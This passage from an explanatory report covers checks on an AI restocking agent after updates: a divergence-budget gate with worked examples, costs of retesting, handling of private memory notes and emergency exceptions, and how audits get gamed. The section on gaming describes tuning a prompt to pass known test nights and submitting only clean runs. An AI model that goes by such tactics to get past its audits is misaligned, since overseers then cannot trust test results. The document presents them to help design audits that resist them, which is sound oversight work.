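The wholesaler can sometimes block a bad change instead of detecting it later. Ariq and Shahid (2026), in *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors*, propose a gate that compares the old and new versions of a model on past cases that the operator held back when preparing the update. For each case, the gate measures how far the probabilities of the possible actions have moved. It accepts the update only if the largest movement stays within a limit chosen in advance.

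The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions of p × ln(p/q), where p is an action's old probability and q its new one. Suppose one case is the night with full shelves and a discount. The old agent orders nothing with probability 0.98 and overbuys with probability 0.02. If an update raises overbuying to 0.10, the divergence is 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10), or 0.051. If the budget is 0.05, the gate rejects the update because the divergence exceeds it.

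However, if the update raises overbuying only to 0.09, the divergence is 0.043 and the gate accepts it, although the agent now overbuys more than four times as often. A second update could then raise overbuying from 0.09 to 0.20 and also pass, with a divergence of 0.045. The divergence between that version and the certified agent is 0.153, so a check against the certified agent would have stopped the second update. Ariq and Shahid recommend comparing with a stable reference in this way because small accepted changes can add up.

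The gate can also block improvements. An update that cuts overbuying from 0.02 to 0.0001 has a divergence of 0.086, so the gate rejects it. Divergence measures how much behaviour has changed, not whether it has become safer, so the operator has to test the new version's quality separately.

For the stored cases, the guarantee is that no accepted update moves the action probabilities by more than the budget, ε. For other cases, the limit becomes ε + Lρ, where ρ is the greatest distance from any relevant case to the nearest stored one, and L is the most the divergence can change per unit of distance. Ariq and Shahid didn't estimate L or ρ in their experiment, so it supports the guarantee only for the stored cases. The check could miss a rare danger that resembles none of them.

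They tested the gate on a small model that recognises six physical activities from phone sensors. The model learned from one group of people after another, and forgetting is the accuracy it lost on earlier groups.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every update | 93.04% | 1.01 |
| Gate with a budget of 0.05 | 88.48% | 0.00 |
| Accept no updates after the first model | 84.42% | 0.00 |

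The gate reduced forgetting by about one point but lowered accuracy by more than four points, which is a poor trade-off unless the old behaviour is important. The result also comes from a sensor model, which is very different from an agent.

When an update changes a model's weights, the gate can accept a blend of the old and new versions. The wholesaler can't blend two versions of a prompt this way, but it could compare several complete drafts. If the provider doesn't return probabilities, the wholesaler would have to estimate them from repeated runs, and the result would no longer be exact.

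### Costs and false alarms

Suppose the restocking agent makes 15 model calls a night at two cents each. A full retest of 300 nights costs $90, and a quick one costs $9. Twelve full retests a year would cost $1,080, and the ten warehouses can share them because they use the same model, prompt and tools. Weekly quick tests with the live notes add $468 a year for each warehouse, so the yearly total is $5,760. This is affordable for agents that may spend up to $6 million a year between them. It would be harder to justify for an agent that answers a few emails a day, or for one that takes hours to complete each run.

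Hsu and colleagues propose testing a shared platform once and using that result for each agent on it. For low-risk agents, they would accept a record compiled from documents and settings, without tests. Staff time to review changes may cost more than the computing, and Srivastava lists this burden as unknown.

The three grades also limit the disruption from false alarms. If a model monitor raises a false alarm every week, the wholesaler only pays for 30 simulated nights each time. If every alarm suspended the agent, an employee would spend much of the year approving orders by hand, and might soon start approving them without checking them.

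### Private notes and urgent fixes

Memory snapshots can contain sensitive information. The restocking agent may have noted that a supplier's manager is ill, and a personal assistant's notes could include its owner's medical appointments. The wholesaler can keep the full notes on its own servers and give outsiders only dated hashes. It should add a secret random value before hashing, because somebody could otherwise guess a short note and check it against the hash. Hsu and colleagues allow for an independent assessor to run the tests on site. Deleting old snapshots protects people but prevents auditors from replaying the nights they cover, so the wholesaler has to choose how long to keep them.

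Security fixes can't always wait for a retest. If somebody finds a flaw in the ordering tool, the wholesaler should repair it the same day. It could lower the spending cap or require approval for each order until the auditor has tested the repaired tool. Srivastava would record every exception with a reason, an approver and an expiry date. The expiry date matters because temporary changes tend to stay. AWS says common causes of drift include settings changed during an incident and experiments that nobody reversed. An auditor should also count the exceptions, because a wholesaler that declares an emergency every week is avoiding the tests.

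### Gaming the tests

A deployer who knows the 300 test nights can adjust the prompt until the agent passes them, perhaps without intending to cheat. Keeping the tests secret helps only for a while, because the deployer learns something about them from every pass or fail. Hsu and colleagues propose comparing agents across institutions on hidden scenarios that change regularly. The restocking auditor could combine 150 fixed nights, which show how the agent has changed, with 150 new ones. If the agent passes all the fixed nights but fails several new ones of similar difficulty, the wholesaler has probably tuned it to the test.

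Selective reporting can make a bad agent look good even if every reported result is genuine. An agent that breaks its limit on 1 per cent of nights has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 nights without a breach. If the wholesaler repeats the test 20 times, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one clean result, and it could submit only that one.

To prevent this, the wholesaler could register each test in the protected log before starting it, so that a missing result would be visible. It could still practise on an unregistered copy, so an outside assessor should run the most important tests. Hsu and colleagues assign separate levels to claims based on documents, on the deployer's tests and on an independent assessor's tests, so a reader can see how much depends on the deployer's word.

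The auditor can also check the log against other companies' records. Suppliers send an invoice for every order, and the auditor can request copies from them directly. An invoice for 900 units with no matching order in the log would show that the log is incomplete, whatever the test results were.
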